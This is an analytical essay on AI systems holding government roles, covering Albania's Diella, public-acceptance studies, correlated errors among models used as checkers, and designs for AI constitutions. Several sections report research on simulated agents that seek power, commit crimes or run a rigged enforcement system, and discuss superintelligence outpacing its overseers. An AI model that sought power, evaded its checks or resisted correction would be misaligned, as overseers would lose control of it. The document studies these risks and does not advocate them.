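Rama defended Diella at the United Nations General Assembly on 25 September 2026. According to Zëri's *Rama* (2026), he said that Albania had not meant to transfer sovereignty from people to machines, and that no machine has democratic legitimacy. He argued that every decision that affects the public requires a legal mandate, a human institution and a named person who can be called to answer for it. This position is reasonable and close to that of many of his critics, but it is very different from the promise of 2025, which was that an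 AI would make tenders honest by taking the decision away from officials. If a named official still has to answer for each decision, that official also needs the power to make it.

The government has continued on these more modest terms. On 7 October the economy minister said that procurement would start using AI that autumn, according to Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi*. In mid-November the government presented a central purchasing body, which the United Nations' procurement agency is helping to train. Kokonozi (2026) reported in *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* that a second virtual assistant, Gjoni, would soon join Diella in procurement.

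The government also planned AI assistants for 83 members of parliament by the end of 2026, according to McCarthy Tétrault, a Canadian law firm. The assistants would record sessions, brief members on debates they had missed and suggest replies to opponents. Rama's party won 83 seats in the 2025 election. The assistants would have no vote, but whoever writes their instructions could influence what a majority of the parliament hears and says.

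### Other AI office-holders

Before Diella, Romania's government introduced an AI "councillor" called Ion in March 2023 to summarise what citizens wanted. Kayser-Bril recounts that the prime minister's live conversation with Ion was staged, and that Ion's website had stopped responding by early 2025. The United Arab Emirates announced in June 2025 that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of its cabinet from January 2026. Only Kazakhstan's SKAI, on the board of the state holding company, has a vote.

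| System | Title | Role | Step of delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ion, Romania | Councillor | Meant to summarise citizens' wishes | Advice |
| National Artificial Intelligence System, UAE | Advisory member of the cabinet | Analysis for ministers, without a vote | Advice |
| Diella, Albania | Minister of state | Helps people apply for public services | Routine administration |
| SKAI, Kazakhstan | Board member | Advises, and casts one of eight votes | Voting |

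A system's title is a poor guide to its power. MiDAS had no title and made about 40,000 findings of fraud, while an AI minister that has an avatar and has delivered a speech in parliament has been helping people with online forms. A citizen who wanted to know how much a government had delegated to software would learn more by looking at the systems in its benefits office than at its list of ministers.

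Conspicuous systems attract scrutiny, which may be useful. Reporters from several countries have followed Diella, and the actor Anila Bisha has sued for €1 million over the use of her face and voice, according to DW. Robodebt, by contrast, ran for more than a year before it became a national scandal.

### Whether people accept a machine's decision

Survey results vary widely with the question asked. In 2021 IE University in Madrid asked 2,769 people in 11 countries about reducing the number of members of parliament and giving those seats to an algorithm. About 75% of Chinese respondents and 51% of Europeans were in favour, while 60% of Americans were opposed. But the question combined two proposals, and having fewer politicians is popular by itself.

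The Pew Research Center asked 5,023 American adults in June 2025 how big a role AI should play in various tasks. About 70% wanted it to play at least a small role in looking for fraud in benefit claims, while about 60% wanted it to have no role in deciding how to govern the country. Most respondents therefore accepted some use of AI in the kind of work where MiDAS had failed. They may have imagined a program that found suspects for an investigator rather than one that convicted them.

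The few people who have been able to vote for an AI have mostly chosen not to. Kayser-Bril mentions a candidate in England who promised in 2023 to follow policies chosen with AI and won 99 of some 36,000 votes. In 2024 a man who wanted an AI to run Cheyenne, Wyoming, won 327 of about 11,500 votes. Most unknown candidates do badly, so these results are weak evidence of what voters think about AI.

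When researchers compare decision-makers directly, people usually prefer a mixture of humans and AI. Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich (2020) had 572 Germans each judge one of three ways to set the European Union's budget. Participants rated politicians working with an AI about as fair and effective as politicians alone, but tended to regard an AI deciding alone as illegitimate. Similarly, in a more recent experiment by Anthis and colleagues on AI safety budgets, participants were least satisfied when a single AI wrote the policy.

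How people react when they lose matters more for a government's stability. Ruotong Wang and colleagues (2020) told online workers that an algorithm had either approved or rejected them for a valuable qualification. Those it rejected thought it much less fair than those it approved did, and the result affected workers' opinions more than being told that the algorithm was biased against some groups. People may therefore accept or reject a system based more on whether it favours them than on whether it is fair.

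This is also true of human decisions, so refusals by machines need to be compared with refusals by people. Gizem Yalcin and colleagues (2022) did this in ten studies of companies' decisions, such as whether to grant a loan. People who got what they wanted were less pleased if an algorithm rather than a person had decided, while people who were refused reacted about equally badly to either. If this also holds for governments, an AI would not face much more anger than officials do over each refusal, but it would get less credit for each success, which would be a serious handicap if its main claim to office were good results.

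How the decision is made can change these reactions. Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) showed Dutch participants stories about a refused visa and a suspected welfare fraud. Explaining the algorithm's decision increased their trust, but telling them that outsiders could inspect the algorithm did not. In a study of about 6,000 Americans, Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia (2022) found that people thought human judges fairer than AI judges, but that a chance to be heard and an understandable decision offset much of the difference. In a British survey of 3,513 people, published in 2025 by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, about two-thirds said a procedure for appealing against an AI's decision would make them more comfortable with it.

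These studies measure people's reactions to a single decision, usually an imaginary one or one with little at stake. None follows people who receive adverse decisions from the same system year after year, as a family wrongly accused of fraud might. They also measure trust, which a persuasive explanation can produce even when the decision is wrong. A kinder letter about the same false debt would not have left the victims of Robodebt better off. If it had persuaded more of them to pay, lawyers might have taken even longer to find a test case.

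## Whether AI systems can check and balance one another

Courts, journalists and members of parliament took years to stop the faulty benefit programs in Australia, the Netherlands and Michigan. Other AI systems could review the same decisions within hours, so a government might use one AI to check another, much as constitutions give judges the power to check ministers.

The best-known argument for dividing power in this way comes from James Madison's *The Federalist 51* (1788), a newspaper essay defending the proposed American constitution. Madison thought written limits alone would not stop the branches of government from taking one another's powers. Each branch needed "a will of its own". Its members should depend as little as possible on the other branches for their appointment and pay, and should have personal motives to resist when another branch overreached. A senator who lets the president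 take over lawmaking, for example, loses importance along with the Senate. Madison made an exception for judges, whom other branches may appoint, because a judge with a permanent post soon stops depending on whoever granted it.

### What a veto adds

Dividing power also makes policy harder to change. In *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995), the political scientist George Tsebelis uses "veto player" for any person or body that must agree before a policy can change. The more veto players there are, and the more their preferences differ, the fewer changes they will all accept.

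Suppose a city spends £55 million a year on buses, and its treasurer and transport office must both agree to any change. The treasurer wants to spend £40 million and the transport office £60 million, and each accepts only figures at least as close to its ideal as the present one. The treasurer would accept anything from £25 million to £55 million, and the transport office anything from £55 million to £65 million, so spending stays at £55 million. If the transport office wanted £50 million instead, both would accept any figure from £45 million to £55 million.

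It would make no difference if the original two also needed the agreement of a mayor who wants £50 million. Tsebelis's *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (2000) shows that a veto player whose wishes lie between those of the others never adds a constraint, because that player will accept any change the others accept. In France, a president from the same side as the parliamentary majority hardly restrains it. But when President Mitterrand faced a right-wing majority, he refused to sign its decrees, and it had to pass the same measures as ordinary laws.

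Copies of one AI model with the same instructions have the same preferences, so a thousand of them with a veto each would count as a single veto player, apart from their random errors. The number of offices held by AI systems would therefore be a poor guide to how far a constitution divided power.

A regime in which policy is hard to change may also not last. Tsebelis suggests that when a political system cannot produce change, judges or bureaucrats may start making policy themselves, or the regime may have to be replaced. Poland-Lithuania was an extreme case. From 1652, a single member of its parliament could end a session and cancel everything it had passed. In the thirty-year reign of Augustus III, only one parliament passed any laws. Foreign powers bribed members to use the veto, which kept the country weak. A new constitution abolished the veto in 1791, but by 1795 Russia, Prussia and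 Austria had divided the whole country among themselves. Anyone who gained control of an AI with a veto could obstruct a government in much the same way.

### Whether AI officers would have separate wills

AI systems do not need ambition to oppose each other. A government could instruct one AI to look for reasons to grant an asylum claim and another to look for reasons to refuse it, as opposing lawyers do. It could also train an auditing AI whose only goal is to find mistakes. This opposition might be more reliable than the rivalry between branches that Madison described, since officials from rival branches sometimes make deals.

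Madison's condition about appointment is harder to meet. If one company trains both the auditor and the system it audits, that company can change both. A permanent post would not make an AI judge independent, because whoever can retrain it can still influence its rulings. The courts, the ministries and the parliament could each choose their own supplier, which would be closer to what Madison wanted. He proposed giving the two houses of the legislature different modes of election and different principles of action, so that they would be as little connected as possible.

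Giving two AI systems opposing aims does not protect against a mistake they both make. If the AI arguing for an asylum seeker and the AI arguing against both misread a statute in the same way, neither will point out the error.

### The arithmetic of shared failure

Majority voting makes errors extremely rare if the voters err independently, but a small overlap between their errors removes most of the benefit. Suppose that each copy of an AI errs in 1% of cases, and that a tenth of those errors are common to all the copies. In 0.1% of cases every copy is then wrong, and so is the majority. In the remaining cases, each copy errs independently about 0.9% of the time. With three copies, the majority's error rate is

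0.001 + 0.999 × (3 × 0.009² × 0.991 + 0.009³) ≈ 0.0012

| Number of copies | Majority's error rate if all errors are independent | If a tenth of errors are common to all copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 0.12% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.101% |
| 9 | 0.000001% | 0.100% |

Adding copies cannot bring the last column below 0.1%. In an office that decides a million cases a year, this overlap would raise the number of cases that five copies get wrong from about ten to about 1,000. Adding a hundred more copies would prevent about seven of those errors, while halving the share of common errors would prevent about 500. The overlap would also make appeals less useful, because if every copy wrongly refused an applicant, another copy hearing the appeal would refuse them too.

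### How often different models make the same mistakes

A government could use models from different developers instead of copies of one model. Current evidence suggests this helps, but much less than one might hope.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models from 21 providers the same mathematics problems, and every model failed on 5.2% of them. No method of choosing among the models' answers could therefore have been right more than 94.8% of the time. A prediction based on how often pairs of models failed together would have been that all 67 would fail on only about 2.3% of the problems, so testing models in pairs can make a large group look safer than it is. The 5.2% figure represents just 17 problems, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

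To estimate how many independent opinions a panel contains, Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. If k judges have an average correlation of r between their errors, they are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

independent votes. The correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. However many similar models joined the panel, it could never be worth more than 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. The majority was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, hardly better than the best single model at 71.8%. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same individual records would have reached about 94%.

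Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of unclear sentences, since Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as correct. Panels of people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes on three sets of questions, but this standard favoured them because it came from people's answers.

Models also share errors about law. According to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, so on about 14% of questions the vote was wrong even though at least one model was right.

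An office could avoid this by sending every disagreement to a person instead of taking a vote. But Kohli's results suggest that this would take a lot of human work. All nine models agreed on only 319 of the 1,000 items, so people would have had to decide the other 681. The models were also wrong on 29 of the items they agreed on. Kohli chose many items on which people disagree, so routine cases might need far less human work.

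The overlap may be even greater in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among typical human forecasters. A cabinet that asked all three models to predict a policy's effects might learn little more than it would from asking one.

This problem may persist as AI improves. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors overlap more among accurate models and among models from the same developer. Better models make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those mistakes may be common to all of them.

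### Choosing a checker

When one model checks another, the dangerous cases are those in which both accept the same false claim. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for how often this happens. If the models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is r, both accept a false claim with probability

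p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose a model accepts 20% of false claims. A checker from the same developer also accepts 20%, and its errors have a correlation of 0.36 with the model's, so 9.8% of false claims get past both. A checker from another developer has a lower error correlation with the model, 0.26, but accepts 25% of false claims, so 9.5% get past both. The second checker is more independent, but its lower accuracy cancels nearly all the advantage.

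Gorbett and colleagues found a similar pattern in 15 models from five families. They used simple classifiers to read each model's judgement from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. A government choosing an auditor should therefore care at least as much about its accuracy as about who made it.

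They also developed a test that needs no answer key, which would be useful because governments often lack one. An office could ask two models whether an applicant meets a condition and, separately, whether the applicant fails to meet it. If both models answered yes to both questions, they would have made the same error, whether or not the applicant met the condition. In the models' written answers, this kind of test caught between 30% and 78% of shared errors. It cannot catch the rest, because two models that consistently give the same wrong answer look just like two models that are right.

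### A charter and a mediator

Checks and balances also have to restrain officials who want more power. In *Democracy-in-Silico*, Srinivasan and Patapati (2025) simulated a small democracy to test whether better institutions would make AI agents seek less power. The 17 agents were ten citizens, four legislators from different parties, a prime minister, a journalist and a mediator. Over ten legislative sessions, they faced a 40% budget shortfall in the fourth and a severe water shortage in the ninth, along with rumours that a council member was diverting water to political allies.

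The researchers compared three arrangements, all with first-past-the-post elections. The first had minimal rules and open debate. The second added a charter to the legislators' and prime minister's instructions, telling them to include minorities, state trade-offs openly and put public welfare first. The third also had the AI mediator summarise the arguments and propose compromises. A program searched the agents' speeches, bills and media reports for signs of power-seeking, such as proposals to ban the opposition from a debate, and gave more weight to severe signs.

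| | Minimal rules | Charter | Charter and mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking score | 1.85 | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| Polarisation | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Policies enacted | 2 | 6 | 9 |

The mediator had no veto. It seems to have helped by bringing the legislators' positions closer together, which, according to Tsebelis's theory, also makes new policies easier to pass. In the budget crisis, for example, it proposed a wealth tax with independent audits and an expiry date, which gave each party something it wanted.

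However, the power-seeking score depends on the agents' wording, so a charter that tells them to talk about public welfare might lower the score without changing what they are willing to do. The researchers also wrote volatile characters, with childhood traumas and phrases that could make them lose their composure, which gave the mediator an unusual amount of conflict to calm. They ran each arrangement only a few times, and their table has no result for proportional representation, which they say they tested. The table also has no result for a mediator without the charter, so it doesn't show how much the mediator would have achieved alone.

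### Stated rules and enforced rules

The charter worked only as far as the agents chose to follow it. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, compared stated rules with rules that software enforced. They rebuilt the town from the Emergence World study with ten agents, all running on a Grok model because the original Grok town had been so violent. They ran the simulation 79 times, for two or three simulated days each.

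In some runs, every action left a signed entry in a record that nobody used. Agents committed an average of 8.7 crimes per run, compared with 12.3 without a record. The researchers did not consider this difference meaningful, because individual runs varied from no crimes to 33. In other runs, software checked each action against a list of prohibited ones and refused to carry out any crime. It refused 341 attempts over 18 runs, and no crimes occurred. The design more or less guaranteed that result, but it did not ensure that the society would work. In one of the first three runs with this rule, most of the agents ran out of energy and died.

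Punishment was much less effective than refusal. When the signed record served as proof, 36 of 39 reported crimes led to a sanction, compared with 21 of 50 when proof depended on witnesses. There were also fewer crimes in total with the signed record, 118 compared with 154. But one agent, Anchor, received 54 of the 57 sanctions in these runs, and the median time from a sanction to the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour. Anchor had been instructed to create conflict, and it treated being reported as more conflict. Madison's system relies on officials who mind losing their power or position, and a penalty does little to deter an AI that has no reason to avoid it.

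The last experiment tested what happens when the institution that enforces the rules is dishonest. The researchers divided the agents among three organisations and let one run the whole system. While it was honest, no crimes occurred. When the researchers programmed it to cheat, it let its own agents commit 71 crimes, upheld none of the agents' 42 complaints, and upheld all 55 of its own false accusations. They then gave each organisation its own copy of the record and let an action take effect only if the other organisations accepted it. The same attempts to cheat now produced no crimes and no false convictions.

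The agents did little to protect themselves from the cheating organisation. They complained more on the second day than on the first, though no complaint had succeeded, and none proposed removing any of the organisation's agents. This suggests that current AI systems may report abuses but do nothing more when the reports have no effect.

The experiment has important limits. All the agents used one model, a single agent committed most of the crimes, and nobody could attack the enforcement software. The researchers designed the system they were testing, although they registered their plans in advance and published every run. Such software can enforce only rules that a program can apply with certainty. It could stop a treasury from paying more than a legal limit, but it could not determine whether a payment was fair. The cheating organisation never tried to block the others' lawful actions.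 If it had, requiring every other organisation to accept an action might have caused the same paralysis as the Polish veto.

### Three designs for AI institutions

Some of the oldest evidence on self-government comes from small communities. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied villages that had managed shared pastures, forests and irrigation canals for centuries without a central authority running them. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 let villagers send only as many cows to the common pasture as they could feed through the winter, which neighbours could easily check. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom identified eight principles that such institutions tended to share:

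- It is clear who may use the resource.
- The rules suit local conditions.
- Most of the people affected can help to change the rules.
- Monitors answer to the users.
- Penalties start small and rise with repeated offences.
- Disputes are cheap to settle.
- Outside authorities respect the community's right to organise.
- Larger systems consist of smaller ones nested inside them.

In *Self-governing systems*, Pitt, Mertzani and Ober (2025) adapt these ideas to groups that include both people and AI. One of their examples is a shared office where an AI turns off the heating and lights to save energy, while the staff want to stay warm and see their work. They recommend rules that the group can change while the system is running, reliable monitoring, penalties that members can appeal, and limits on what the group may decide. People should give informed consent and be able to withdraw it. Withdrawing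 consent is much easier in an office than in a country, where someone who objects to the government's AI would usually have to emigrate.

The rising penalties Ostrom described worked on farmers who needed their neighbours' goodwill, but Anchor's behaviour suggests they may not work on AI. Pitt and colleagues also note that a rule about automatic termination would affect an AI differently from a person.

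In *Constitutional agents for online governance*, Schneider proposes a way to govern online communities, where whoever controls the server usually has most of the power. Each community would write a constitution in ordinary language, and an AI agent would run the community according to it. The constitution could set the share of votes needed to amend it and let a large majority of members overrule the agent. The platform hosting the communities could impose its own constitution, which would take precedence over theirs. Schneider used to think that the basic rules should be in ordinary software, which always produces the same result from the same votes. He has reluctantly come to prefer an AI, because people without technical skills can write its instructions and it can consider a community's values as well as its procedures.

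Having an AI agent interpret a community's rules would make them much easier to write and change, but the agent would also interpret the clause that lets members overrule it. If it miscounted the votes or decided that a proposal was out of order, members would have to appeal to the system they were trying to control. A community could avoid this by having simple software count the votes and suspend the agent, while leaving matters of judgement to the agent.

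Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, considers a much more powerful system, a superintelligence with a narrow public task such as checking that countries comply with a treaty. Human institutions could suspend, replace or dissolve it, and would have to renew its authority regularly. Rost still expects the arrangement to fail in several ways. Legislators can judge a central bank by its results even when they cannot follow its reasoning, but if an AI were far more capable than its overseers, they might be unable to judge its explanations, its results or the effect of their sanctions. Checks that used to be independent would then fail together, much as copies of a model do.

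Rost assumes a single superintelligence but suggests that several with different objectives could check one another. Having several would remove the single point of failure, but the evidence on shared errors gives reason to doubt that different objectives would be enough.

| Proposal | Amendment | Expiry | Human veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitt and colleagues | Members change the rules while the system runs, within fixed limits | No set date, but members can withdraw consent | Human values take priority while AI systems are not persons |
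| Schneider | Members vote, with a threshold set in the constitution | None proposed | A large majority can overrule the agent |
| Rost | Rigid limits on any extension of the AI's powers | Regular renewal is compulsory | Human institutions can suspend, replace or dissolve the AI |

### Resisting capture and staying correctable

The three proposals differ partly because they guard against different dangers. Rigid rules make an AI government harder for a small group to capture, but also harder for anyone to correct.

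Suppose five guardians control changes to a governing AI's instructions. Each has a 10% chance of falling under a plotter's control, and in ordinary times each has a 90% chance of supporting a change that the AI needs. If these chances are independent, the number of guardians who must approve a change strongly affects both the plotter's chance of forcing one through and the chance that a needed one passes.

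| Approvals needed | Chance that the plotter can force a change | Chance that a needed change passes |
|---|---|---|
| One of five | 41% | Over 99.9% |
| Three of five | 0.9% | 99.1% |
| All five | 0.001% | 59% |

A three-of-five rule looks like the best compromise here. But if the guardians were copies of one model, and a single flaw gave the plotter control of all of them, the chance of capture would be 10% under every rule. Mixing people and AI systems among the guardians would probably reduce this danger, if the people did not simply approve whatever the AI systems recommended.

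A constitution can also set different thresholds for different changes. It might require all five guardians to agree to extend the AI's powers but let any two suspend it. This would make the AI difficult to capture while keeping it easy to correct. A plotter who controlled two guardians could still suspend the AI, so the government would need staff who could take over the AI's work.

When veto players deadlock, an AI whose mandate has no expiry date stays in office, because nobody can assemble the votes to remove it. With an expiry date, the mandate would end if they could not agree to renew it. Several American surveillance powers that dated from the Patriot Act of 2001 lapsed this way in March 2020. The House, the Senate and President Trump could not agree on how to renew them, so they expired without any need for a majority to abolish them.

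An expiry date is less useful when a country cannot do without the thing that expires. Since 1689, the English and later British parliament has limited how long the laws authorising army discipline last, at first to a year or less and now to at most five years. Renewal regularly gives Parliament a chance to set conditions, but it could hardly let the army dissolve during a war. A government that had no way to pay pensions without its AI would find it similarly hard to refuse renewal, and the AI's supplier would know this.
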